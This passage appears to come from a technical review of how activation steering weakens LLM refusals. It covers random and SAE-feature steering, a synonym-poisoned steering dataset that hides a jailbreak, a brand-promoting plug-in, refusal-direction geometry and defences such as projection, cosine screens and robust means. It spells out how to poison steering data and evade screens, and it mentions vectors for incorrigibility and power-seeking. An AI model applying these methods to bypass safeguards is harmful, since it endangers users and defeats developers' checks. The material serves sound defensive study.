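Li and colleagues compared the average size of the change in ASR before and after projection, across all traits and strengths. Projection shrank it by 15 to 25% in the five larger models and by 11% in Qwen2.5-3B. For Qwen2.5-14B under prefix injection, for example, the average change went from 20.6 points to 17.4. These averages include falls in ASR as well as rises, so they don't measure how much added risk projection removes. Projection can also reduce the benefit of a vector that made the model safer.

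### Why projection repairs so little

The cosine accounts for 85% of the variation in some models, yet removing the overlap repairs only about a fifth of the disturbance. Both can be true if the trait vectors also overlap with a second direction that affects refusal. Suppose refusal depends equally on two directions, and every trait vector overlaps four times as much with the second as with the first. The overlap with the first direction then predicts the damage perfectly, but removing it leaves four-fifths of the damage.

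This is close to the first of Li and colleagues' two explanations, that refusal occupies more than one direction, as Wollschläger and colleagues had found. In the abstract of the version published in July 2026, Li and colleagues accordingly attribute the damage to overlap with a refusal "subspace", which can span several directions.

Their other explanation is that later layers can rebuild what projection removed. In the toy example, suppose a neuron in a later layer activates only when an activation's first number exceeds 3, and subtracts the excess from the second number. The patched vector produced (5.8, 3.6), so the neuron subtracts 2.8 and leaves (5.8, 0.8). The dot product with (−1, 3) is now −3.4, so the model's tendency to refuse has reversed even though the vector had no component along the refusal direction. At strength 0.5, the first number would have reached only 2.2 and the neuron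 would have stayed inactive.

The experiments don't separate the two explanations, but adding the patched vector and tracking the activations' component along r through the later layers could. If that component stayed at its unsteered value while the ASR still rose, other refusal directions would be the more likely cause.

### Random directions and harmless features

Korznikov and colleagues began with 1,000 random vectors, which have no meaning. They added each one to the activations of several open models and counted harmful answers to JailbreakBench requests. The models gave no harmful answers without steering, but random steering raised the rate to between 1 and 13%, depending on the model and the request. Averaged over all 100 requests, the rate was 4.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.8% for Qwen2.5-7B.

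The automated judge had instructions to count incoherent or repetitive answers as safe, so broken output doesn't explain the result. People checked 100 of the answers it had marked as harmful and agreed with 94 of its labels. The steering was also mild enough that Llama-3.1-8B lost less than 1% of its accuracy on MMLU, so a developer who tracked only general ability would have noticed almost no change.

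Korznikov and colleagues then tested 1,000 SAE features from Goodfire's autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B. On the full set of requests, steering with these features weakened refusals about as much as steering in random directions. On a single request studied in more detail, the features weakened refusals slightly more, by one to four percentage points. Steering with 817 of the 1,000 features produced a harmful answer to at least one request, and the worst feature did so for 35. The most harmful features had innocuous labels, such as verbs expressing possibility, lists of options and brand identity.

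The paper's text gives 353 as the number of features that worked on five or more requests, but a figure caption gives 668. The lower number looks more plausible, since 387 of the random directions also worked on five or more requests, with a similar average rate.

These results make it hard to patch the problem with a list of banned features. Removing features associated with harmful content, as Goodfire did before launching Ember, would not catch a feature for brand identity. Korznikov and colleagues used that feature, through Goodfire's public API at its default settings, to get harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B. Screening features on a few harmful requests wouldn't work well either, because a feature that got the model to answer one request usually failed on requests from other categories. Banning every feature that worked on at least one of the 100 requests would remove four-fifths of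 the features tested. Korznikov and colleagues also report that combining random vectors can produce a vector that works on a much wider range of requests, although not in every model.

Some answers obtained through the API began with a disclaimer, or in one case a refusal, and then provided what the user had asked for. Xiong and colleagues had traced the damage from compliance and JSON steering to the opening words of an answer, but in these cases a cautious opening didn't prevent a harmful continuation. The paper includes only a handful of such answers, so it's unclear how common they are.

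To test the overlap explanation, Korznikov and colleagues compared the 30 most harmful features with the refusal direction. The mean cosine was 0.027. Activations in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 numbers, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, positive or negative. The overlap was therefore little more than expected by chance. For some features it had the wrong sign. One feature that broke 25 requests pointed very slightly towards refusal.

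They conclude that steering disrupts the nonlinear process by which a model arrives at a refusal, and doesn't merely suppress a finished refusal signal. They also found that steering did much less damage in late layers, where that process should already be complete. This reading is reasonable, but they didn't examine the process itself, and their evidence against simple overlap is stronger than their evidence for this explanation.

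### How both audits can be right

The two groups measured different things.

| | Li and colleagues | Korznikov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors | Nine trait vectors from contrastive pairs | Random directions and SAE features |
| Strength | A multiple of the vector's own length | A fraction of the average activation's length |
| Layer | Where steering changed the traits most | A fixed depth, or the layer of the SAE |
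| Requests | As written and in two jailbreak templates | As written |
| Main measure | Difference in ASR between positive and negative steering | Share of harmful answers |

Li and colleagues tested vectors with a range of cosines and found that the cosine predicted the damage. All the harmful features that Korznikov and colleagues compared had cosines close to zero, so their data can't show whether a larger overlap would have mattered. The data do show that a vector can cause damage with almost no overlap. Overlap may well be one of several causes.

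The slope that Li and colleagues use also misses one kind of damage, because it captures only effects that reverse with the sign of the vector. Suppose a vector raises the ASR from 5% to 35% at both strength 1.5 and strength −1.5. Its slope is (35 − 35) / 3 = 0, so the vector looks harmless. If pushing the activations far enough in any direction disrupts refusal, that part of the damage cancels out of the slope.

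In the models that Li and colleagues tested, effects mostly reversed, so little would have cancelled. Llama-3.1-8B seems to behave differently. Li and Kasneci, who also worked on the trait-vector audit, later found that ordinary trait vectors weakened this model's refusals in both directions. A power-seeking vector raised its ASR under refusal suppression by about 21 points at both 1.5 and −1.5 strength. The first audit used the older Llama-2, while Korznikov and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B for all their SAE experiments, so part of the disagreement may come from the choice of model.

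The two audits found effects of similar size on requests without jailbreak templates. The average change in Li and colleagues' models was between 1.5 and 4.2 points, compared with 3.8% and 4.6% from random steering in Korznikov and colleagues' audit. This comparison is rough because the steering strengths differed. Li and colleagues found much larger effects when they combined steering with jailbreak templates, which Korznikov and colleagues didn't try. Li and colleagues didn't test random vectors of the same length as their trait vectors, which would show how much of the damage left after projection comes from pushing the activations in any direction.

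The two audits have different implications for projection as a patch. Projection takes little compute and should help somewhat if a vector points clearly against refusal. If the vector's cosine is close to zero, as with the harmful SAE features, projection removes almost nothing. At a cosine of 0.03, it would leave more than 99.9% of the vector's length, and the patched vector would behave almost exactly like the original. A strongly negative cosine is a reasonable warning sign, but a cosine near zero is not evidence that a vector is safe.

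### Learning which direction to remove

Li and Kasneci proposed a patch that doesn't depend on the standard refusal direction. It learns a separate direction for each steering vector and removes that instead. (They call the method CAST, but it is unrelated to the conditional steering method of the same name.) The search minimises the loss of refusals on harmful requests under two constraints:

- the steered model's answers on prompts about the trait must stay close to those under the original vector
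- refusals of harmless requests must not increase

The method estimates the loss of refusals by comparing the steered and unsteered models' probabilities for words such as "cannot" in the first four tokens of an answer. After removing the learned direction, it rescales the vector to its original length.

The table gives the average ASR at strength 1 across three traits and seven kinds of request, one plain and six with a jailbreak.

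| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Refusal projection | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

These figures, unlike those from the first audit, show how much added risk each patch removes. Refusal projection removed 45% of the added risk on Qwen2.5-14B but only about 13% on Qwen2.5-7B and 15% on Llama-3.1-8B. In the worst combination of trait and attack on Llama-3.1-8B, it made almost no difference (51.2% before and 51.4% after).

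Removing the learned direction worked much better and mostly preserved the traits. On average, the patched vectors kept 88% of the original effect on Qwen2.5-14B and slightly strengthened it on the other two models. They raised refusals of borderline harmless prompts by at most 4.2 points compared with the original vectors. The patch also held against three automated attacks that weren't used to learn the direction, but Li and Kasneci didn't test an attack designed to defeat it.

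They interpret the result as evidence that the damage lies in one separable component of the vector, but the geometry allows a weaker interpretation. Removing one freely chosen direction and rescaling can turn a vector into any other vector of the same length less than 90 degrees away. The search is therefore choosing a replacement from a very large set and doesn't have to find an existing fault. The results on the Qwen models also support the weaker interpretation, because the ASR fell below that of the unsteered model. Deleting a harmful part and leaving a neutral remainder would only have restored the baseline, so the new vectors must have added some resistance.

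Li and Kasneci also tried removing two, four or eight learned directions from the power-seeking vector and found no better trade-off than with one. But by the same geometry, any vector that results from removing several directions can also result from removing a single, suitably chosen one, so the result is weak evidence about how many directions refusal occupies.

A developer can't reuse one learned direction for every trait. The directions for different traits had cosines between 0.24 and 0.84 with each other. When Li and Kasneci averaged three of them and removed the average from a sycophancy vector on Qwen2.5-7B, the added ASR fell from 10.6 points to 4.7. Removing a direction learned for sycophancy itself brought the ASR to 5.5 points below the baseline. Finding each direction takes about 90 minutes on one data-centre GPU for the smaller models. That is practical for a company that ships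 one vector, but much less so for a service that offers thousands of SAE features. Li and Kasneci didn't test any SAE features.

### Why a check at one strength may not hold at another

Cosines and projections both rely on a direction having a stable meaning. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents a concept as a direction in its activations, so a larger strength means more of the same concept, and adding two vectors combines their concepts. Hewitt's four-task vector contradicts the claim about strength, and the pair of vectors with an unrelated sum contradicts the claim about addition.

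Hewitt found these vectors by optimisation, so they may be unnatural in a way that ordinary steering vectors are not. Hewitt replies that optimised vectors often steer better than differences of means, that an average of activations is an odd object too, and that anyone relying on the distinction should define what makes a vector natural. The challenge is fair, but it doesn't show how often ordinary vectors behave this way. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be linear in some contexts, and recommends relying on strong evaluations instead of assuming linearity.

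An ordinary vector can be nearly harmless at one strength and very harmful at another, even within the usual range. One example is the corrigibility vector that Li and Kasneci computed with CAA for Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows how many points it added to the model's attack success rate (ASR).

| Strength | As written, original vector | As written, patched vector | Prefix injection, original vector | Prefix injection, patched vector |
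|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.7 | −0.1 | +1.6 | +0.1 |
| 1.0 | +16.1 | +0.3 | +14.9 | +1.0 |
| 1.5 | +43.7 | +7.1 | +47.2 | +12.5 |

A developer who tested the original vector only at strength 0.5 would have found less than one added point on plain requests, and a user who then tripled the strength would have got 44. The patch also weakened as the strength grew. Li and Kasneci had learned the direction at strengths of 0.5 and −0.5, where it removed nearly all the damage, but at 1.5 it left 12.5 points under prefix injection. (Their statement that the patched vectors stay within five points of the baseline refers to averages over the three traits.)

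These results support the earlier caution about testing at only one strength. They also suggest, though less strongly, that a check on one vector doesn't carry over once an operator adds a second. The evidence is weaker here because Hewitt's tasks were ordinary steering goals such as negative sentiment. But separate checks can fail even if the vectors' effects are linear. In the earlier threshold example, one vector lowered a plain harmful request's score from 8 to 6, and the model still refused. A second vector with the same effect would also pass that test alone, but together they would lower the score to 4, and the model would answer. Nonlinear effects like Hewitt's would make the combined result even harder to predict from separate tests.

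One response is to test a range of strengths. In *LSMAS (LLM Security Modeling via Activation Steering)*, Kuang, Ismail and colleagues raise the strength in small steps and look for tipping points, where a slight increase makes the model bypass its guardrails. Testers should also check the quality of the answers at each step. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, harmful compliance in Falcon3-7B rose with strength and then fell, because the answers stopped making sense and so counted as safe.

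Developers can't choose a steering strength by quality alone, though. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that the choice still rests largely on rules of thumb and proposes a two-step method. The developer first finds the largest strength at which the model still works properly, then picks the strength below it that best produces the desired concept while keeping the loss of quality within a limit. Neither step measures refusals, and Korznikov and colleagues got harmful answers even though they also chose their strengths to preserve general ability. A developer using this method would therefore need to add a limit on the ASR.

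Testing one vector at ten strengths is manageable, but three vectors at ten strengths each make 1,000 configurations. An operator who fixes the vectors and strengths before release needs to test only the configuration that users will get. A service that lets users combine vectors and set their strengths can't test every configuration, so it would also have to check the answers as the model produces them.

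## A shared steering dataset that hides a jailbreak

Developers who compute their own steering vectors know which texts went into them, but someone who downloads a steering dataset has to trust the supplier. In June 2026, Aidakhmetov and colleagues showed that a dishonest supplier can hide a jailbreak in such a dataset. In their scenario, the supplier publishes a bundle for an open model and advertises a harmless-looking behavior, such as answering in Spanish. The bundle contains contrastive pairs of texts, the steering vector computed from them, a recommended strength, and a certificate with which the customer can confirm that the vector was computed from those texts.

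The bundle can pass the customer's three checks (recomputing the vector, reading the texts and trying harmless prompts) and still jailbreak the model, because the supplier has replaced a few words in the texts with near-synonyms that turn the vector away from refusal.

### How synonyms can turn a vector

Replacing one word in a text slightly shifts the text's activation. Shifts from random replacements largely cancel in the average, but a supplier with a private copy of the model can choose replacements whose shifts add up.

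In the earlier bullet-point example, the clean vector was (3, 1), at right angles to the refusal direction r = (−1, 3). Suppose the edits shift the activation of every text that asks for bullets by (0.2, −0.6), and that of every other text by (−0.2, 0.6). The two averages move from (4, 3) and (1, 2) to (4.2, 2.4) and (0.8, 2.6), so the poisoned vector is

v′ = (4.2, 2.4) − (0.8, 2.6) = (3.4, −0.2)

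The poisoned vector's cosine with r is about −0.37. Steering the token (1, 2) with it at strength 2 gives (7.8, 1.6), whose dot product with r is −3, while the clean vector left it at 5, so the model's inclination to refuse has reversed. The push towards bullet points has grown from 3 to 3.4, so to a customer who checks only the formatting, the poisoned vector seems to work slightly better than the clean one.

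The steering vector is the difference between the two sides' average activations, so shifts in opposite directions add up. If no text's activation moves by more than a distance d, coordinated edits can move the vector by up to 2d. Aidakhmetov and colleagues prove a version of this bound based on the number of edits and how similar the replacement words are. Random shifts of length d in 20 pairs would typically move the vector by only about d√(2/20), or 0.32d. Adding more pairs reduces the effect of random shifts but doesn't help against a supplier who edits the new pairs too.

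### Eight poisoned vectors

Aidakhmetov and colleagues poisoned datasets for two models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The four advertised traits were answering in Spanish, answering in French, writing in lowercase and using bold text. Each dataset had 20 pairs, and each pair consisted of a prompt with the relevant instruction, which the researchers left unedited, and the same prompt without it. They ran the attack three times for each of the eight combinations of model and trait, and tested the vectors on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. For comparison, they steered with the vector from the unedited texts at the same strength.

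Averaged over the three runs, attack success rates (ASRs) were 20 to 55% with the poisoned vectors. With the clean vectors, they stayed below 11% in seven of the eight cases. The increase from clean to poisoned vectors was largest for lowercase on Llama, from 4% to 55%, and smallest for Spanish on Llama, at 19 points.

The exception among the clean vectors was the lowercase vector on Gemma, which already had an ASR of 25%. It also produced lowercase text on only 14% of harmless prompts. A careful customer would have rejected it, poisoned or not, so this case shouldn't count as a successful disguise.

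Otherwise, the poisoning was well hidden. In six cases, it changed the rate of the advertised behaviour by at most seven points. In the other two, the rate rose by 11 points for Spanish on Gemma and 8 points for lowercase on Llama.

The clean vectors were close to right angles with the refusal direction, with cosines of at most 0.10 in either direction. After poisoning, their cosines with the opposite direction, −r, averaged between 0.22 and 0.59. More rotation generally went with more damage, although the order isn't exact:

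| Model and trait | Rise in cosine with −r | Rise in ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, bold text | 0.49 | 44 points |
| Llama, lowercase | 0.47 | 51 points |
| Gemma, bold text | 0.37 | 25 points |
| Llama, Spanish | 0.35 | 19 points |

Vector length explains little here, although a longer vector would also do more damage at the same strength. In seven cases the poisoned vector was between 0.96 and 1.20 times as long as the clean one. For bold text on Llama it was 1.78 times as long, because the clean vector was unusually short, so the extra length may account for part of that 44-point rise.

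All these results come from steering the model only while it reads the prompt. When the researchers kept two of the poisoned vectors on throughout the answer, at lower strengths, the ASR still reached 43% and 40%.

The attack takes only about ten minutes per dataset on one data-centre GPU. It requires access to the target model's weights, and the largest model tested had 8 billion parameters. The researchers did not test whether texts poisoned for one model also poison a vector computed from them on another model. This matters for shared datasets because people can reuse the texts with other models, while a finished vector fits only one.

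### What the customer's own checks can catch

The certificate proves only that the published vector is the difference of means computed from the published texts. A poisoned bundle also passes this check, because the supplier edited the texts before computing the vector.

A digital signature can show who published a file and that nobody has altered it since. This helps when an intruder tampers with an honest supplier's upload, but not when the supplier is the attacker. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit*, audited eight current tools, including llama.cpp, repeng and steering-vectors, and found that none verifies signatures or hashes (short fingerprints that change when a file does). Four can also run code hidden in a downloaded file as they load it, which is a more conventional danger and arguably a worse one.

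Reading the texts doesn't help much either. The attack replaced about 120 words across the 40 texts of a dataset, or three per text. This was about 6% of the words it was allowed to change. Typical replacements were "describe" for "write", "poetry" for "poem" and "concise" for "short". A few were odder, such as "receipt" for "recipe", but a customer who has never seen the originals would probably mistake those for careless errors.

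A simple program that lists every pair whose texts differ in more than the instruction might do better. In an honest dataset of this kind, only the instruction differs, but the attack edits both texts and benefits from pushing them in opposite directions. To avoid detection, the supplier could make the same replacements on both sides, but then most of the shift would cancel in the subtraction. Aidakhmetov and colleagues didn't test this check, and it wouldn't work for datasets whose pairs are meant to differ in other ways too.

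Testing the vector on harmless prompts also fails to reveal the jailbreak. A model would answer a request for a soup recipe anyway, so pushing it further from refusal changes nothing the customer can see.

Harmful requests do expose the problem, and Aidakhmetov and colleagues conclude that any check of a shared vector must include them. The test can be small. If a vector has an ASR of 20%, the lowest in this experiment, and each answer is an independent draw, the chance that 20 harmful requests all get safe answers is 0.8²⁰, about 1%. A few harmful answers would be a good reason not to deploy the vector, though they wouldn't prove that someone had poisoned the data, since vectors made from clean data can weaken refusals too.

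### An AI auditor that reads one text at a time

The researchers also gave the texts to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and asked it to flag anything harmful, jailbreak-like or tampered with. It flagged all 128 harmful prompts in a control set, and none of the 128 harmless prompts or 320 unedited dataset texts. It flagged 17 of 960 texts from the poisoned datasets, or 1.8%.

Most of those flags came from clumsy synonyms. Eleven of the 17 were versions of one request to explain a refrigerator to a ten-year-old. The edits had replaced "refrigerator" with words like "bartender", and the auditor took the result for a child-safety problem. The jailbreak appears only when someone averages the texts' activations, so an auditor that judges texts one by one has little to find.

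The 1.8% figure somewhat understates the auditor's usefulness. A cautious customer would reject a whole dataset over one suspicious text, and by that standard the auditor would catch more than one dataset in fifty. But the auditor flagged nothing in at least one of the eight combinations, and a supplier can run the same audit before publishing and remove whatever it flags.

*Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes this kind of filtering applied to poisoned data for fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights. The data appear only to encourage short answers, but they also covertly train the model to favor a target such as the United Kingdom. To hide this, the researchers discarded every sample that matched any of about 100 word patterns related to the target. They also had an AI judge, briefed on the attack, rate each remaining sample three times, and discarded any sample with at least one rating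 that showed positive sentiment.

### Why refusal projection works so well here

The refusal projection patch removed only part of the damage caused by ordinary trait vectors, but it works much better on these poisoned ones. In the bullet-point example, v′ · r = −4 and r · r = 10, so the part of the poisoned vector along r is −0.4 × (−1, 3) = (0.4, −1.2). Subtracting it from (3.4, −0.2) leaves (3, 1), which is the clean vector. The patch undoes the attack exactly because the edits moved the vector only along r.

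Real edits also move the vector in other directions, so the recovery isn't perfect. Across the eight cases, projection lowered the ASR by 9 to 51 points and closed an average of 82% of the gap between the poisoned and the clean vector. In three cases the ASR fell to the clean level or below. The advertised behaviour changed by at most nine points, and by about zero on average. A vector with a cosine of −0.59 keeps 81% of its length after projection, and the remainder carries nearly all of the formatting or language effect.

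On trait vectors such as sycophancy, the same projection removed only 15 to 25% of the disturbance in the five larger models that Li and colleagues tested. Li and Kasneci used a measure closer to the one used here, and projection still removed at most 45% of the added risk, so most of the difference is probably not due to the choice of measure.

Projection works better on the poisoned vectors than on the sycophancy vector because the damage got into them differently. The poisoned vectors come from a search for the largest possible cosine with −r, which concentrates the damage in the component that projection removes. Nobody designed the sycophancy vector to weaken refusals, so its harmful part can lie along several directions or emerge in later layers. The 82% also excludes any harm that the clean vector does by itself, and projection changed the ASR of the seven well-behaved clean vectors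 by at most five points.

The experiment also made the defense easier than it would be in practice, because the defender removed exactly the direction that the attacker had targeted. A real customer would estimate the refusal direction from other prompts and get a slightly different direction. If the cosine between the two estimates is c, projection removes a fraction c² of the push along the attacker's direction, which is 81% for c = 0.9 but only 25% for c = 0.5.

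Two samples of ordinary harmful requests should give similar estimates of the refusal direction, but the direction varies between kinds of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal and found that the cosine similarity between them was typically 0.4 to 0.6, with a few pairs nearly perpendicular. Steering with any of these directions still produced a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. This suggests that a supplier could target a refusal direction that the customer isn't removing.

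### Screening vectors by cosine

A customer who knows the refusal direction can also reject any vector that points too far away from it. In these eight cases, a threshold between 0.10 and 0.22 would have separated the clean vectors from the average poisoned ones.

Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested this screen against an attacker who knows about it. They reran the attack on their strongest case, lowercase on Llama, and accepted only edits that kept the vector's cosine with −r below a cap. With the cap at 0.10, the ASR was 5.7%, compared with 4.3% for the clean vector and 55% without a cap, so the attacker regained only 3% of the gap between the clean and uncapped vectors. Across five caps from 0.05 to 0.30, the figure never exceeded 9%. At the 0.10 cap, the model still wrote in lowercase on 87% of harmless prompts, so the screen stopped the jailbreak while the lowercase steering still worked.

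This is good evidence for the screen on one model and one trait, but it doesn't establish a safe threshold for other vectors. At the loosest cap, the lowercase vector reached a cosine of 0.21 and added only four points of ASR. The uncapped vectors all added at least 19 points, including the least rotated, which had an average cosine of 0.22. Differences in steering strength may explain part of this gap, but customers also use different strengths.

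The capped search may also have been weaker than it needed to be. It stopped at 0.21, even though the cap allowed 0.30 and the uncapped search had reached 0.48. A more persistent attacker might get closer to the limit and do more damage.

The screen would also let through nearly all of the harmful SAE features that Korznikov and colleagues compared with the refusal direction. It could reject a sycophancy vector built from an untampered dataset, but that seems acceptable given how such vectors affect refusals.

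### Attacks along other directions

In the adaptive test, the attacker still tried to turn the vector along the standard refusal direction r, but by a smaller amount. An attacker who knew about the screen could instead look for another direction u that weakens refusal and is at right angles to r. A vector turned along u would have a cosine of about zero with r, so it would pass the screen and projection would remove almost nothing.

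Such directions exist in at least one of the poisoned models. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions that control refusal by using optimisation instead of averaging activations. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, though performance in Gemma-2-2B fell noticeably beyond four. A cone here is the set of directions made by mixing a few perpendicular basis vectors in any non-negative proportions. Every mixture should control refusal, although the weakest worked less well as the number of dimensions grew.

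They also found that removing one refusal direction from the activations weakened another in later layers, even though the two were at right angles. An attacker could exploit this too, since it is the same later-layer effect that may limit projection on trait vectors.

To find directions that don't interact, Wollschläger and colleagues added a stricter requirement that removing either of two directions leave the other's presence in the activations unchanged at every layer. Several directions met this requirement and still controlled refusal, although each new one was less effective than the last. In Gemma-2-2B, removing four or more of them together jailbroke the model more often than removing the standard direction.

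More recent work on Llama-3.1-8B, the other poisoned model, is somewhat more reassuring. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) tested how many directions are needed to control refusals of harmful requests. One was enough both to cause and to suppress them, and using up to five added little. But in the same experiments, different methods of computing the direction gave distinct directions that worked about equally well, so the result doesn't show that guarding one direction is enough.

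An attacker could also target the model's recognition of harm instead of refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) measured a separate harmfulness direction in GPT-OSS and found that its cosine with the refusal direction was only 0.16. By the c² rule, removing the refusal direction from a steering vector would leave about 97% of a push along the harmfulness direction. If the model no longer represents a request as harmful, it may not refuse, even with its refusal mechanism intact.

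It is unclear whether synonym-like edits can turn a vector far enough along any of these directions, because none of the follow-up work described here has tried it on steering data. Wollschläger and colleagues did suppress one of them, an independent refusal direction, by adding optimised strings of characters to harmful prompts, which jailbroke the model 36% of the time. But such strings face far fewer restrictions than synonyms in a dataset that people will read. The standard direction may also be easier to influence with ordinary words, since it comes from the difference between two kinds of ordinary text.

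Customers could respond by removing several directions at once. This does little harm if the advertised trait doesn't depend on them, but customers can remove only directions that someone has already found. Li and Kasneci's learned direction is a more promising candidate, but they didn't test it on poisoned vectors. Robust averaging, the subject of the next section, works on the training pairs instead of the finished vector.

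### A bundle that improves refusals and promotes a brand

A malicious supplier may have a goal other than weakening refusals. Yan and colleagues built a plug-in that strengthens refusals, as advertised, but also makes the model recommend a chosen brand. It contains two steering vectors and a small selector that determines which one to add based on the activations.

They tested it with six brands on five open models, and counted how many neutral consumer questions led to an answer that mentioned the brand. On Llama-3.1-8B, mentions of Coca-Cola rose from 27% to 98%, while refusals of harmful requests rose from 84% to 98%. Across all models and brands, the plug-in raised mentions from between 4 and 60% to between 62 and 100%. (Yan and colleagues call this share the attack success rate, but it isn't comparable with the ASR for jailbreaks.)

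The test on harmful requests exposes a poisoned Spanish vector, but it would make this plug-in look like an improvement. Refusal projection would also be a poor patch, because removing the refusal direction would weaken the useful vector and probably leave the promotional one mostly intact. Yan and colleagues report that their defence, which suppresses unusual changes to the activations while the model runs, cut the success rate by 80% in the configuration they evaluated. They give few details of that test, so it's hard to say whether the result would hold in other settings.

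Restricting the file format might help more. The control vectors that llama.cpp loads are plain lists of numbers that can't include a selector, so software that accepts only this format should block this design. A supplier could still publish a promotional vector that is always on. In one comparison, such a vector led the model to mention Coca-Cola in 89% of answers. It also lowered refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 64%, a drop that a small safety test could easily miss.

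## Corrupted training pairs and robust averaging

The synonym attack changed a few words in many texts. A cruder attack replaces whole contrastive pairs in the steering dataset. Pairs can also be corrupted by accident, because developers often generate them automatically and some come out wrong. Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, measured how much corruption a steering vector can tolerate. They also tested a patch that changes only how the software averages the texts' activations.

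### Replacing up to 40% of the pairs

The researchers computed difference-of-means vectors for six behaviours in three models, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B. The behaviours were coordinating with other AIs, preferring immediate rewards, seeking power, seeking wealth, wanting to survive, and incorrigibility (resisting correction). Each dataset had 1,000 multiple-choice pairs, 800 for computing the vector and 200 for testing it. The researchers corrupted up to 40% of the 800 training pairs in three ways:

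- random text: strings of random characters, about as long as the real texts, replace both texts in a pair
- swapped labels: the text that shows the behaviour goes on the side without it, and the other way round
- another behaviour: pairs for one of the other five behaviours replace the original pairs

Each vector was scored by how strongly the steered model preferred the answer that shows the behaviour to the one that doesn't. This measures how well steering works. None of the experiments counted refusals or harmful answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks.

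### Shorter vectors and turned vectors

Simple arithmetic predicts most of what corruption does to the vector. Let v be the clean vector and p the corrupted share of the pairs. Random texts have about the same average activation on both sides, so they cancel in the subtraction and leave (1 − p)v. A swapped pair contributes −v on average instead of v, which leaves

(1 − p)v − pv = (1 − 2p)v

Both kinds of corruption shorten the vector without changing its direction. If a fraction p of the pairs are for another behaviour, whose vector is u, the result is (1 − p)v + pu, which points between v and u.

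The table shows the result for p = 30%, assuming u and v both have length 1. It uses the cosines between behaviours from the Llama model, in which the coordination vector has a cosine of −0.67 with the incorrigibility vector and 0.80 with the power-seeking vector.

| What replaces 30% of the coordination pairs | Push towards coordination | Cosine with the clean vector | Push towards the injected behaviour |
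|---|---|---|---|
| Random text | 1 → 0.70 | 1.00 | – |
| Swapped labels | 1 → 0.40 | 1.00 | – |
| Incorrigibility pairs | 1 → 0.50 | 0.91 | −0.67 → −0.17 |
| Power-seeking pairs | 1 → 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.80 → 0.86 |

In the measurements, random text and swapped labels barely changed the steering vector's angle, though swapped labels shortened it much more than random text did. Only training pairs for another behaviour systematically changed its direction.

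A shortened vector is easy to repair by increasing the steering strength. With 30% of the labels swapped, steering at 2.5 times the strength would restore the original push. The experiment did not allow this adjustment, because the researchers chose each strength with the clean vector and then kept it fixed. A developer who tuned the strength on the corrupted vector would probably see less damage from swapped labels than the paper reports. Anderson and colleagues also say that such tuning could make steering almost immune to this kind of corruption.

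### Up to 20% does little harm

Steering mostly still worked when 10 to 20% of the pairs were corrupted. Random text had little effect even beyond that, but swapped labels weakened most behaviours considerably. Pairs for an opposed behaviour did the most harm, because they weakened the intended behaviour and also moved the model towards the opposed one, although this shift didn't occur in some tests on Mistral and OLMo.

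The incorrigibility row in the table shows that a clean coordination vector pushes the model away from incorrigibility, and that the corrupted vector does so less strongly. Part of the second effect, the measured rise in incorrigibility, may therefore come from weakening that push. The developer still ends up with a more incorrigible model than the clean vector would have produced.

Ordinary tests could easily miss the change. Scores on a 100-question version of MMLU hardly moved, and at moderate levels of corruption, steering still produced the intended behaviour. To detect the injected behaviour, a developer would need some idea of what it was and test for it specifically.

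Injected pairs might also weaken refusals. Li and Kasneci found that a power-seeking vector made Llama-3.1-8B easier to jailbreak. A dataset with many power-seeking pairs could have a similar but weaker effect, though nobody seems to have measured this.

### The Lee–Valiant robust mean

A robust mean is an estimate that stays close to the average of the good data even when some of the data are bad. The patch computes a robust mean for each side of the dataset and subtracts one from the other as usual.

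The estimator that worked best comes from Lee and Valiant (2022), in *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in Very High Dimensions*. Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, turned it into a practical procedure:

1. Take half of the activations, split them into ten groups and average each group. The median of the ten averages, taken separately for each number in the activation, gives a rough centre m.
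2. Discard the activations farthest from m. The share to discard is the developer's estimate of how much of the data is corrupted.
3. From what remains of the other half, compute each activation's difference from m. Add up these differences, divide by the total number of activations n, and add the result to m.

In symbols, the estimate is m + (1/n) Σ(x − m), where the sum covers the activations x that remain in the other half. (Anderson and colleagues summarise the method slightly differently, as giving distant points less weight.)

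For example, suppose each activation is a single number and ten texts carry the label for the behaviour. The first five have the activations 3, 5, 4, −4 and 4, and the other five have 5, 5, 3, 5 and −4. Someone swapped the labels of the two texts at −4. The mean of the eight correctly labelled texts is 4.25, but the two swapped texts lower the ordinary mean to 2.6.

With so few texts, each of the first five can be its own group, and their median is 4. The procedure discards the two activations farthest from 4, which are the −4s. The remaining texts in the second half differ from 4 by 1, 1, −1 and 1, which add up to 2. The estimate is 4 + 2/10 = 4.2. If the texts on the other side are a mirror image, the steering vector is 4.2 − (−4.2) = 8.4. The ordinary mean would have given a steering vector of 5.2, and clean data would have given 8.5.

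In the steering experiments, the patch worked well against most corruption. With up to 30% random text, the patched vector steered as well as one computed from the good pairs alone. With swapped labels, it steered nearly as well until corruption reached 40%. The patch also largely reversed both effects of injecting an opposed behaviour, and it barely affected steering on clean data. However, even with a larger dataset of 8,068 training pairs, it removed only part of the damage.

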